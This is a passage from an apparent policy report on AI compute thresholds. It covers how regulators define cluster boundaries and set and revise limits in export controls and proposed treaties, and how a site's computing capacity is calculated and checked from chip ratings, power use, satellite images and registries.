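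That separation could help BIS as well as the operators, because officials can check machines reserved for certain customers more easily than a share of a worldwide pool. But it would make the service less flexible and more expensive.

BIS also expects data centers to check whether anyone in the listed places directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, although the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A customer with a large Chinese minority shareholder might therefore need a close look but fall outside the rule. The headquarters test is easier to apply than a full ownership test, but it gives companies a reason to move their headquarters.

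Shortly before the rule, NVIDIA had tried a simpler customer test, telling data-center customers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A revenue share is easy to find in a company's accounts, but it measures how much the company depends on Chinese customers, not how much computing power they receive. A giant cloud company that earned a few per cent of its revenue in China could supply far more than 12 million TPP there, while a small company that earned 60% of its revenue there might supply very little.

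SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled because of the November rule, AIAIAI.FYI reported in early December. SemiAnalysis also found that banks had put related loans on hold. Both findings cover the whole rule, including the new licence requirement for five countries, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the way BIS drew the boundary. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

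Even under a wide definition of linked sites, a Chinese company could rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected data centers without exceeding the limit at any of them. It would have trouble training one large model across these sites, but it could run a finished model at all ten as easily as at one, because each user's question is a separate task. Since BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, the customer's total across all suppliers would be the more relevant figure.

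No single supplier can see that total. BIS dealt with a similar problem in the AI Diffusion Rule by making buyers who used the small-order exception certify their purchases from all exporters. It could ask cloud customers for a similar certificate. A customer could lie, but BIS could compare the certificates that different suppliers submitted.

A reporting rule can use a narrower boundary than an export control, because its purpose is to inform the government. Owners could report each site separately and list its fast connections to other sites, including the bandwidth and who owns the machines at the other end. The regulator could then work out which sites belong together and revise the answer as networks improve. Under an export control, a company has to know in advance whether it needs a licence, so the regulator can't wait until later to decide which sites to combine. The best test for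 export controls is probably whether an operator can run one customer's job on the machines at both sites. This test excludes sites joined only by backup links, and the operator knows the answer from its own scheduling software.

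## Setting the level and revising it

After choosing a unit and a boundary for clusters, a drafter still has to pick a number. The limits in American rules and in proposals for international agreements range from 16 H100s to about 100,000. Any exact figure is partly arbitrary. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares the choice to setting a road speed limit, where nobody can show that 65 miles per hour is right and 66 is wrong. But a limit can fit its purpose well or badly, and a short calculation is often enough to tell which. Hardware also keeps getting faster, so a limit that fits today may not fit in two years.

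### Working back from a purpose

If the purpose is to find sites that can train large models, the useful quantity is the time a training run would take:

time = training compute ÷ (capacity × utilisation)

The 2023 executive order set a limit of 10^20 operations per second (op/s) for clusters and a threshold of 10^26 operations for models. A cluster at the limit would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full use. It would take 29 days at 40% utilisation and 46 days at 25%, the average that NVIDIA's engineers found. Any site above the limit could therefore produce a model above the threshold within about seven weeks.

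A smaller site could also reach 10^26 operations by running for longer. A cluster of 5 × 10^19 op/s, half the limit, needs 58 days at 40% utilisation, about as long as DeepSeek spent training V3. This mattered most in the part of the order about foreign customers of American cloud companies. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the 10^26 threshold in that part applied only to models trained on a cluster that itself met the 10^20 limit. A foreign customer could have rented half of such a cluster for two months and stayed outside the provision.

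A drafter can avoid this mismatch by turning the formula round:

capacity = training compute ÷ (time × utilisation)

To cover every site that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, the limit has to be:

10^26 ÷ (7,776,000 × 0.4) ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 op/s

That is about a third of the order's limit, or 32,500 H100s at 16 bits. Allowing 180 days halves it. Assuming 25% utilisation over 90 days gives 5.1 × 10^19, but an owner who ran the chips more efficiently could finish the same run in that time on a cluster below that limit. A cautious drafter should therefore assume high utilisation, even though most owners don't achieve it.

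The limit of 12 million total processing performance (TPP) in the November 2026 remote-access rule can't be meant to catch the same training runs. A cluster of H100s at that limit performs 7.5 × 10^17 op/s at 16 bits. It would take 4.2 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations at full utilization, and more than ten years at 40%.

The threshold makes more sense as a limit on smaller training runs and on running finished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to restrict both training and use. At 40% utilisation, this much hardware could train DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. At 25% utilisation, it could generate about 3 million tokens per second with a 30-billion-parameter model, enough to serve 60,000 people at 50 tokens per second each.

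The AI Diffusion Rule's cap of 790 million TPP per country is harder to reconcile with its purpose of keeping the largest training runs out of most countries' reach. A country that put its whole allowance into one cluster of H100s could have performed 10^26 operations in 59 days at 40% utilisation. The cap would still have prevented much larger runs, and it would also have worked in countries where many owners shared the chips, as would probably have been the case in most.

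### The limits side by side

The next table converts these limits and those in three proposed international agreements. It uses dense 16-bit operations, and the last column assumes 40% utilisation.

| Limit | op/s | TPP | H100s | B300s | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order; Aguirre's cap | 10^20 | 1.6 billion | 101,000 | 40,000 | 29 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country cap | 4.9 × 10^19 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 | 59 days |
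| Miotti's ban | 10^19 | 160 million | 10,100 | 4,000 | 289 days |
| Aguirre's reporting level | 10^18 | 16 million | 1,010 | 400 | 7.9 years |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | 7.5 × 10^17 | 12 million | 760 | 200 | 10.6 years |
| Miotti's licensing level | 10^17 | 1.6 million | 101 | 40 | 79 years |
| Scher's limit on unmonitored clusters | 1.6 × 10^16 | 253,184 | 16 | 4 | 500 years |

The conversions between op/s and TPP assume H100s, whose TPP is 16 times their 16-bit speed in trillions of op/s. The B300 column uses the chip's 16-bit speed for limits in op/s and its TPP of 60,000 for limits in TPP. A limit of 790 million TPP is therefore about half of 10^20 op/s when measured in H100s, but only a third when measured in B300s. Scher's limit can be read in either unit, and the table uses TPP, which gives the stricter result.

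### Limits for international agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes the lowest limit. The paper calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to developing AI far more capable than humans. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors.

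They chose 16 so that nobody could complete a banned run on undeclared chips in a practical time. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. These assumptions deliberately favour a cheat. With 16-bit arithmetic and 25% utilisation, the same runs would take 29 days and eight years.

A hundred such clusters working together could finish the two-year run in about a week, if the network didn't slow them down. The draft therefore counts chips together if they are in the same place, have more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together over any network. It also limits a cluster's total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, to make training across many small clusters harder.

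The limit also had to be high enough not to affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals owned that many. Scher and colleagues stopped at 16 partly because clusters get harder to detect as they get smaller, but they say the limit might have to fall to 8.

One objection is that the limits are far too strict, since companies have trained models with more than 10^26 operations without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s would need centuries to match them. In a post about the training limits, MIRI replies that nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would take. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right choice is to brake. It also expects the agreement to take a year or two to come into force, by which time better algorithms will let a run of 10^24 operations produce a more capable model than it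 does now. How convincing this is depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, which can't be determined from hardware calculations.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limiting a different quantity, the speed at which an AI system runs. Developers would report models that run at more than 10^18 op/s, and governments would forbid any system from exceeding 10^20 op/s. He also proposes a ban above 10^27 total operations across training and use. He argues that a limit meant to prevent superintelligence should be as unambiguous as possible, and that only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate in checking it. The plan would let an owner have a cluster above 10^20 op/s and divide it among several slower systems.

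Aguirre estimates that 10^18 op/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's B200s. The H100 figure is right at 16 bits, but the B200 figure holds only at 4 bits and would be 400 at 16 bits. This mistake is easy to make when a limit doesn't specify a number format.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) is a plan to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for at least 20 years. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the plan would require owners to have a licence for hardware above 10^17 op/s and would ban clusters above 10^19 op/s. It would also require a licence for training above 10^25 operations and ban training above 10^27.

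Dividing a proposal's training limit by its hardware limit gives the time a cluster at the hardware limit would need to reach the training limit. At full 16-bit speed, this is 3.2 years for Miotti's proposal and two years for Scher's. Both hardware limits are meant to make a banned training run impractical for anyone below them. The corresponding time in the 2023 order was 11.6 days, so its cluster limit could only help officials identify the sites where a very large run would be easy.

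A lower limit gives more protection in theory but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Miotti's ban starts at that size, while Scher's limit is about 600 times lower, so enforcing it would depend heavily on sales records, informants and honest declarations. Scher and colleagues accept that finding clusters of fewer than a hundred chips may be quite difficult.

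Lowering the threshold also quickly increases the number of places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. The estimate is from 2023 and includes all data centers, not only those that house AI clusters.

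### How many sites exceed 10^20

BIS estimated in 2024 that zero to 15 companies were over its thresholds. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centers, help explain why that range started at zero. The largest site Epoch AI knew of in August 2024 was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. In September, the Colossus 1 site in Memphis overtook it with 100,000.

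According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that reuses the data, Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed. The speed of 100,000 H100s is 2 × 10^20 op/s at 8 bits, twice the limit, but 9.9 × 10^19 at 16 bits, about 1% below it. Epoch AI's figures are rounded estimates, so the 1% difference means little. But an official who counted 16-bit operations could reasonably have concluded that no site in the world was clearly over the limit.

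By March 2026, the largest site was in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with 690,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.4 × 10^21 op/s at 8 bits, or about 6.8 × 10^20 at 16 bits if its chips also double their speed when the bit length halves. The record rose from roughly the limit to seven times the limit in 18 months.

The number of sites over the limit in late 2026 is less certain, but we can estimate it roughly from their power supply. Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, an average of about 160 megawatts. Reaching 10^20 op/s at 16 bits takes about 130 megawatts of NVIDIA's H100 servers or 70 megawatts of its B300 servers. A few giant sites raise the average, so perhaps half of the 99 exceed the limit at 16 bits. At 8 bits, reaching the limit takes half as much power, so most of them probably exceed it.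 The data also leave out many sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and estimated that they had 44% of the world's AI computing power.

Several dozen sites is therefore a reasonable guess, but far fewer companies own them, because the largest owners have many sites each. Only five companies owned the sites that held the record between August 2024 and March 2026: Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If the reporting rule had come into force, BIS would have received far more reports, but still from only a few companies.

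### What happened to the MTOPS limits

Governments have had this trouble before, with the old limits on computer exports in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). US officials set lower limits for countries of concern, including China, Russia and India, and computers above them needed a licence:

| Announced | Limit for military buyers, MTOPS | Limit for civilian buyers, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
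| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limits went unchanged for nearly four years, then two presidents raised them five times in two and a half years. Over the whole period, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 16 months on average. The military limit rose 95-fold.

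Part of the delay came from a law Congress passed in 1997, in response to Silicon Graphics' sale of computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence the year before. The law required exporters to notify the government of sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The president could raise that level only by sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. The first increase took effect in January 2000, and President Clinton announced the next one on 1 February. Later that year, Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days.

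Computer makers complained that the limits covered ordinary products. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched in August 1999, rated above 2,000 MTOPS, and Apple ran an advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks. Other critics thought the government was raising the limits too readily. When President George W. Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, Congress's auditors objected that his justification focused on which computers would soon be widely available and did not properly assess what a foreign military could do with them.

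That objection applies to a lot of threshold-setting. The government first set the limits by estimating which computers were dangerous, and later by estimating which were common. If a weapons laboratory needed 10,000 MTOPS for some calculation in 1995, it still needed 10,000 in 2002, but by then the government could no longer keep computers of that speed away from it. Raising a limit for this reason is sensible, but it means that the control has failed for everything between the old level and the new one.

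The main control level for computers rose more slowly after adjusted peak performance replaced MTOPS. It went from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70 in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years.

### How quickly a cluster limit ages now

AI clusters are growing much faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, the largest site's computing power doubles every seven months, or grows by a factor of about 3.3 per year. The record for electrical power capacity doubles only every ten months, so roughly two thirds of the growth comes from bigger sites and the rest from chips that do more work per watt.

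Starting from the New Carlisle site in March 2026, that rate gives:

| Date | Largest site, H100-equivalents | Multiple of 10^20 op/s at 16 bits | Time for 10^26 operations at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 690,000 | 7 | 4.2 days |
| March 2027 | 2.3 million | 22 | 31 hours |
| March 2028 | 7.4 million | 73 | 9 hours |

The middle row may be too high. Epoch AI expects the record to return to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when two very large sites are due to open, which suggests slower growth until then. Construction delays or a shortage of money could also break the trend. But the general problem doesn't depend on the exact rate. With a seven-month doubling time, a limit that only the world's largest site reaches will be a tenth of the record 23 months later. A six-month wait for Congress, as in 1999, would last almost as long as one doubling.

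Limits on small clusters become outdated mainly because chips become more powerful. The November 2026 limit equals only 85 NVIDIA Rubin chips, and a single rack of 72 reaches 84% of it. Scher's limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows only one Rubin, since two exceed it with a combined TPP of 280,000. An agreement using Scher's limit would soon cover machines that a small research group might buy, which the choice of 16 was partly meant to avoid. Aguirre expects his own plan to cover smaller and smaller clusters too, and eventually perhaps single chips.

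Better algorithms, by contrast, make a fixed limit too loose over time. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and says newer data suggest a faster fall. At the threefold rate, to keep catching every site that can train such a model, a limit of 10^20 op/s should drop to about 3 × 10^19 after one year and about 10^19 after two.

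A regulator who wants to keep watching the same number of sites therefore has to raise the limit about threefold each year, while one who wants to keep watching the same capability has to cut it by about two-thirds each year. If both start from the same number, their limits differ by a factor of about ten after a year and about a hundred after two. Whether a cluster limit has become outdated depends on which of these purposes it serves.

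### Ways of revising a limit

The simplest remedy is to let an agency change the threshold. BIS used such a power in 2024 when it proposed changing the minimum network speed, though it left the 10^20 limit unchanged. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the training compute threshold without a new law.

Scher and colleagues would let the head of their treaty's technical body change the size of a permitted cluster immediately if waiting would create a security risk. This would allow a quick response to a sudden advance in algorithms. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially just the United States and China, approved it. Either country could veto it, so any lasting change would depend on the two rivals agreeing.

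An agency can act quickly, but it can also do nothing or give in to whoever lobbies hardest. Companies gain directly when it raises a limit, whereas the people a low limit protects are rarely organised, and revisions to the MTOPS limits only raised them.

A scheduled review at least forces the government to decide whether to change a threshold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government periodically reassess a threshold for cloud customers, in consultation with industry. It would define the threshold in total operations, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into operations. A limit on cluster speed would need frequent reviews. If the computing capacity of the largest sites keeps doubling every seven months, a limit that is right at one review will be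 too low by a factor of 3.3 after a year and nearly 11 after two.

The reviewers also need a basis for their decision. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that uses broad tests of AI capability. When a model reaches a given score with less training compute than earlier models needed, the panel would adjust the threshold. The researchers admit the tests are imprecise, so they would leave a large safety margin. To set a cluster limit, the panel would then have to convert the new training threshold into a computing speed, using the same assumptions about time and utilisation as before.

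#### Indexing

Under an index, the limit would change by a formula written into the rule, so companies could calculate next year's limit in advance and nobody would have to negotiate it. But the formula depends on a forecast of growth, and the drafter could easily be wrong by a factor of three after three years. A limit that doubles every seven months rises 35-fold in that time, and one that doubles every ten months rises 12-fold. Both rates are reasonable readings of recent growth, the first in computing power and the second in electrical power.

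The formula could instead track something officials can observe, such as the capacity of the largest reported site. A limit set at a tenth of that capacity would have been about 10,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 69,000 in March 2026. The limit would never fall far behind the industry, but one company could raise it for everyone else by building a giant site. It would also be a poor safety rule, because a site does not become less dangerous when somebody builds a larger one.

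#### The largest N sites

A rank-based rule would cover a fixed number of sites, say the 20 largest in the country. It suits an agency with a small staff because the agency's workload stays the same however fast the industry grows. But an owner can't tell whether its site is in the top 20 without knowing the capacity of the others, which companies often keep secret. A site's rank could also change because a competitor opened a new site. That uncertainty rules the method out for export controls.

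A reporting rule could require all owners above a low fixed limit to file a short inventory of their chips. The agency would then rank the sites and send detailed questions to the largest. Owners would only have to compare their own capacity with a fixed number to know whether they had to file. The government would also have some information about the smaller sites, which could be useful if better algorithms made those sites more important.

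#### Lowering the limit

Regulators who worry about dangerous models, rather than about who has the most chips, have good reason to lower the limit as algorithms improve. A hardware cap is unlikely to slow algorithmic progress enough to make this unnecessary. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how many past advances researchers could still have discovered under various caps on operations or hardware, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Researchers could also use their permitted operations more efficiently or run their hardware for longer. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as hardware.

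But a falling limit eventually becomes impossible to enforce. A limit that started at about 100,000 H100s and fell by a factor of three each year would reach 10,000, where detection begins to weaken, in just over two years, and 16 in about eight. By then much faster chips would have brought many ordinary machines under the rule. Lowering the limit can still gain some years, which may be very valuable if people use them to make AI safer.

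#### Leaving it alone

There is also a good case for not changing the number. A large data center takes years to plan and build, and its owner needs to know at the start which rules will apply when it opens. A fixed limit also lets officials compare one year's reports with the next and gives lobbyists fewer occasions to ask for an increase. Scher and colleagues note that numerical caps are common in arms control because they avoid the disputes that vaguer language causes. Their example is the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a number that did not need updating because the explosive power of a kiloton never changes.

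A fixed limit works better in kilotons than in operations per second, because better algorithms change what a given amount of compute can do but not the damage an explosion causes. A fixed cluster limit is still defensible as a compromise between raising the limit to follow the industry and lowering it to follow the algorithms. It gradually covers more sites as smaller ones become powerful enough to reach it. The number of reports therefore grows, which is tolerable if each report is short. A fixed limit is much more burdensome for export licences, because companies lose sales while officials work through applications for hardware that no longer matters.

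A fixed limit therefore suits reporting, particularly with the two-step arrangement. Export controls need a review at least once a year, with enough notice of changes for companies to adjust. In a treaty against dangerous AI, being able to lower the limit quickly matters more than being able to raise it, so it would make sense to require unanimity only for increases, though Scher and colleagues' draft treats increases and decreases the same way.

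Whichever method a government chooses, it would help if the rule stated its purpose next to the number, for instance "capable of performing 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation". Reviewers could then recalculate the limit when one of those figures changed, and critics could see whether the limit was raised because of a new judgement about danger or just because the hardware had become common.

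## Working out and checking a site's figure

Once a rule defines a unit, a boundary and a limit, the operator has to calculate a single total for the machines in several halls, and an official has to decide whether to believe it. Both jobs are easier if the operator submits the calculations along with the total.

### The order of work

1. List the chips by exact model, with the quantity of each. "H100" is not exact enough, because the plug-in card has only 76% of the speed of the fastest version. Purchase invoices normally show the part number.
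2. Find the maker's declared rating for each model, and ask for it in writing if the maker doesn't publish it.
3. Compare the rating with the datasheet, using the column for the rule's number format and the dense speed. NVIDIA's headline 8-bit figure for the H100, 3,958 trillion operations per second, is the sparse speed. The dense speed is 1,979 trillion.
4. Multiply each rating by the number of chips and add up the results, with a subtotal for each building.
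5. Apply the rule's boundary. Name the buildings and network links inside it, and any linked data centers left out.
6. List planned additions separately, with the date when each should start operating.
7. Record the assumptions: the number format, the title and date of each datasheet, and the treatment of spares and rented machines.

Product names alone can cause errors in the inventory. NVIDIA's GB200 is a board with two AI chips, and a GB200 NVL72 is a rack with 36 of those boards. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the capacity of data centers, warns that people in the industry who mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single AI chips. Someone who took the phrase to mean boards would count 100,000 chips, or 3.6 million if they took it to mean racks. The inventory should therefore count chip packages, since the US rating applies to those.

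### Where the ratings come from

Processor makers publish tables of ratings for exporters. Intel has a separate file for each processor family, with a date and revision number, and calculates the ratings from its own datasheets. AMD published the first version of its table for server processors in April 2026. Both companies give adjusted peak performance (APP), the older rating for computers, but not total processing performance (TPP), so these tables don't help with AI chips. Both supply the figures without any warranty.

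A maker's declaration is good evidence, but it is worth recalculating. In AMD's table for the EPYC 7002 family, the 7262, which has eight cores, has a rating of 1.0291 weighted teraflops (WT), while the 7742, with 64 cores, has only 0.5146. The APP formula gives a different result for the 7742:

64 cores × 16 operations per cycle × 3.4 GHz × 0.3 ≈ 1.0445 WT

That value appears in the table next to the 16-core 7302. The correct value for the 7262, 0.1306, is next to another 64-core model. AMD seems to have sorted the models in one order and the ratings in another. An exporter who copied the table would understate the 7742's rating by half and overstate the 7262's nearly eightfold.

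### What a laboratory can confirm

For chips exported to China under the January 2026 review rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters and do its testing there, and it can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then has to find another.

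The laboratory can test a representative sample of its own choosing. BIS doesn't specify how large the sample must be. If 50 chips in a shipment of 1,000 were faster than declared, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 7% of the time, and a sample of 10 would miss them all about 60% of the time.

The laboratory has to confirm that a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are "at or below" the figures in the application. A speed test can't confirm this for TPP, though it can prove that a declared peak is too low. If an H100 sustains 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the laboratory, its theoretical peak is at least 700 trillion, but a better program might run faster.

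A better method is to test the inputs to the formula. The laboratory can use software to read the number of active processor blocks and the maximum clock speed. It can then fix the clock at a low speed, so that heat and power limits don't slow the chip down, and measure how many operations each block performs per cycle. At 1,000 MHz, an H100 with 132 blocks should perform close to 541 trillion operations per second. If it does, the laboratory can multiply the operations per cycle by the maximum clock speed with some confidence.

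The remaining doubt is whether somebody could turn back on circuits that the maker has disabled, such as 12 of the H100's blocks. A speed test can't show this, so the laboratory would have to examine how the maker disabled them.

Applicants must also declare peak power consumption. The rule doesn't list it among the figures the laboratory must confirm, although a power meter can measure it directly. A confirmed figure would also help an official who later has to compare a site's electricity supply with its declared chips.

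### Chips that are off, spare, slowed or rented out

Theoretical capacity is what the machines could do, so when it is unclear how to count a chip, it is usually natural to count it in full. A drafter can choose otherwise, but should state the choice in the rule.

| Case | Simplest rule | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Installed but switched off | count in full | leave out if inspectors verify that the chips stay off |
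| Spares | count those in connected servers and list boxed ones separately | count boxed ones too |
| Too little power for all the chips | count every chip at its full rating | cap the total at what the power supply can run |
| Clock limit set in software | use the maker's maximum clock speed | accept a lower speed if only the maker can restore the higher one |
| Rented to others | the owner of the chips counts them | owner and customer both report, and each names the other |

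An operator can turn on an idle chip in minutes, so leaving it out of the site's figure makes sense only if someone is checking that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a treaty arrangement in which inspectors continuously verify that hardware is off if they can't verify what it is doing. Continuous inspection would be excessive for an ordinary reporting rule.

Boxed spares are more important for export controls than for reporting, because an owner can easily sell them or install them elsewhere.

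Capping a site's total by its power supply can understate its capacity, even while the operator is waiting for a grid connection, because chips do more operations per watt at lower clock speeds. A site with 60% of the power it needs could slow all its chips down and lose less than 40% of its speed. The cap would also become outdated as soon as the operator brought in a gas turbine.

Software clock limits are even less reliable. Limiting an H100 to 1,200 MHz lowers its calculated peak by about a third, to 649 trillion operations per second, but an administrator can remove the limit with one command.

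The main risk with rented chips is that the owner and the customer both count them, or that neither does. Making the owner responsible for counting them avoids this. For the November 2026 remote-access rule, the operator also needs a separate total of the compute that its Chinese and other listed customers can use under their contracts.

### Checking the figure from outside

The EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of them had set up an independent technical check. Hardware is easier to check than a past training run because it uses power, needs cooling and is recorded in invoices.

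#### Power

The servers at the site with 20,000 H100s and 5,000 B300s would draw about 34 megawatts (MW) at full load. Epoch AI adds 14% for network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers, which brings the total, known as IT power, to 39 MW. To include cooling and electrical losses, it multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. The whole facility should therefore need 47 to 55 MW of capacity.

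Metered electricity consumption typically averages 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. For this site, that means an average of 28 to 44 MW. A metered average of 80 MW would suggest that the operator had left something out, but 15 MW would prove little, because the chips might be idle.

Power use also doesn't show what the machines are for. As Ansari points out, power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and nobody has published false-positive rates for detecting training this way.

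#### Satellite images and permits

Satellite images show cooling equipment, and its type, size and number of fans indicate how much heat a building can remove. At a building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Its estimates of IT power are usually less precise, and it expects 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When it had another figure for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, its cooling model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure.

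A misidentified cooling system can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for the building's size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model can't be used on them.

Air quality permits list backup generators and their capacity. Companies often install enough to run the whole site at peak load, but some of the largest AI data centers have much less, so generator capacity is safer to use alongside other evidence. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

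Satellite images are of little use for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-classification software recognised every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The limit in the remote-access rule is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which need roughly 1 MW, so images can't help much in checking whether a site exceeds it. They also never show who is renting the chips.

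#### Purchases, registries and inspections

Invoices are the best record of which chips an operator bought. An official can compare the quantities received, minus those resold or scrapped, with the inventory. Without access to invoices, the evidence is much weaker. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but this doesn't show which building the chips are in. According to the *Methodology* for its data on chip owners, Epoch AI estimates how many NVIDIA chips the largest cloud companies buy by starting with NVIDIA's disclosure that its top four or five customers supply about half its data-center revenue, then using analysts' estimates to help divide that revenue among them. This method could expose a company that declared only a third of its chips, but it couldn't show that the figure for one site was 20%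 too low.

A chip registry would link each serial number to an owner and a location. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry, and seven include on-site inspectors. An inspector can choose servers at random, check their serial numbers against the registry, and read each chip's model and maximum clock speed from its software. An inspection won't reveal a second building that the operator hasn't declared, but a registry might show that chips are missing.

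For rented capacity, the provider's billing records are probably the best evidence. According to Ansari, cloud companies already record the types of chips they allocate, the hours used and the network layout. But these records cover only one provider and don't include machines a customer owns.

### From megawatts to H100-equivalents: Huawei's Horinger site

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of a campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images and public documents. They left out one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI servers. The cooling equipment on the other four finished buildings indicated 286 MW of IT power.

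Only three of the four were running. In one image, moving fans had left coloured ghosts, and in another there seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. The three account for about 225 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the group's database, assumes that 76% of the racks are full, because that is the reported rate for the surrounding development zone:

225 MW × 0.76 ≈ 170 MW

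The next step is to work out which chips use that power. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled the buildings with the chips it was selling about four months before each one opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or roughly 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the servers and network. From Huawei's disclosures, they put a 910C at 0.76 of an H100:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

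The 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. In 8-bit operations per second, the central estimate is 1.6 × 10^20 and the range is 0.7 to 2.8 × 10^20. If a limit like the one in the 2023 US executive order applied here, an official with only this evidence couldn't be sure that the site exceeded 10^20.

If the power figure alone were off by a factor of 1.4, the estimate would change to about 58,000 or 113,000. The choice of chip can matter even more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 840 per megawatt, while Horinger has about 480. Applying Omaha's ratio to Horinger would give 143,000, just above the top of the published range. Epoch AI expects newer chips to raise Omaha's ratio to about 2,300 by 2028.

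Cottier and Bye also checked their result against Huawei's sales. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs, so the site would have about 11% of them. That share is plausible for one of China's largest AI data centers, and it rules out a count that is far too high. But they had already used the sales data to decide which chips to assume, so the check isn't fully independent.

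### Common errors

Most mistakes in a filing change the total by a recognisable factor:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Total exactly twice the expected one | sparse speed; doubling a datasheet speed that already counts both operations in a multiply-accumulate; 8-bit speed under a 16-bit rule |
| Total exactly half the expected one | multiply-accumulates counted once; a dense speed halved by mistake; boards with two AI chips counted as one chip |
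| Total 8 or 72 times too high | speed of a whole server or rack entered for each chip |
| TPP 8 or 16 times too low | speed not multiplied by bit length |
| H100 speed 8% too high | general clock speed used for the tensor cores |
| H100 speed 9% too high | all 144 blocks in the design counted, not the 132 active ones |
| TPP of 40,000 for the fastest B300, not 60,000 | 8-bit speed used, or the sparse 4-bit speed halved |
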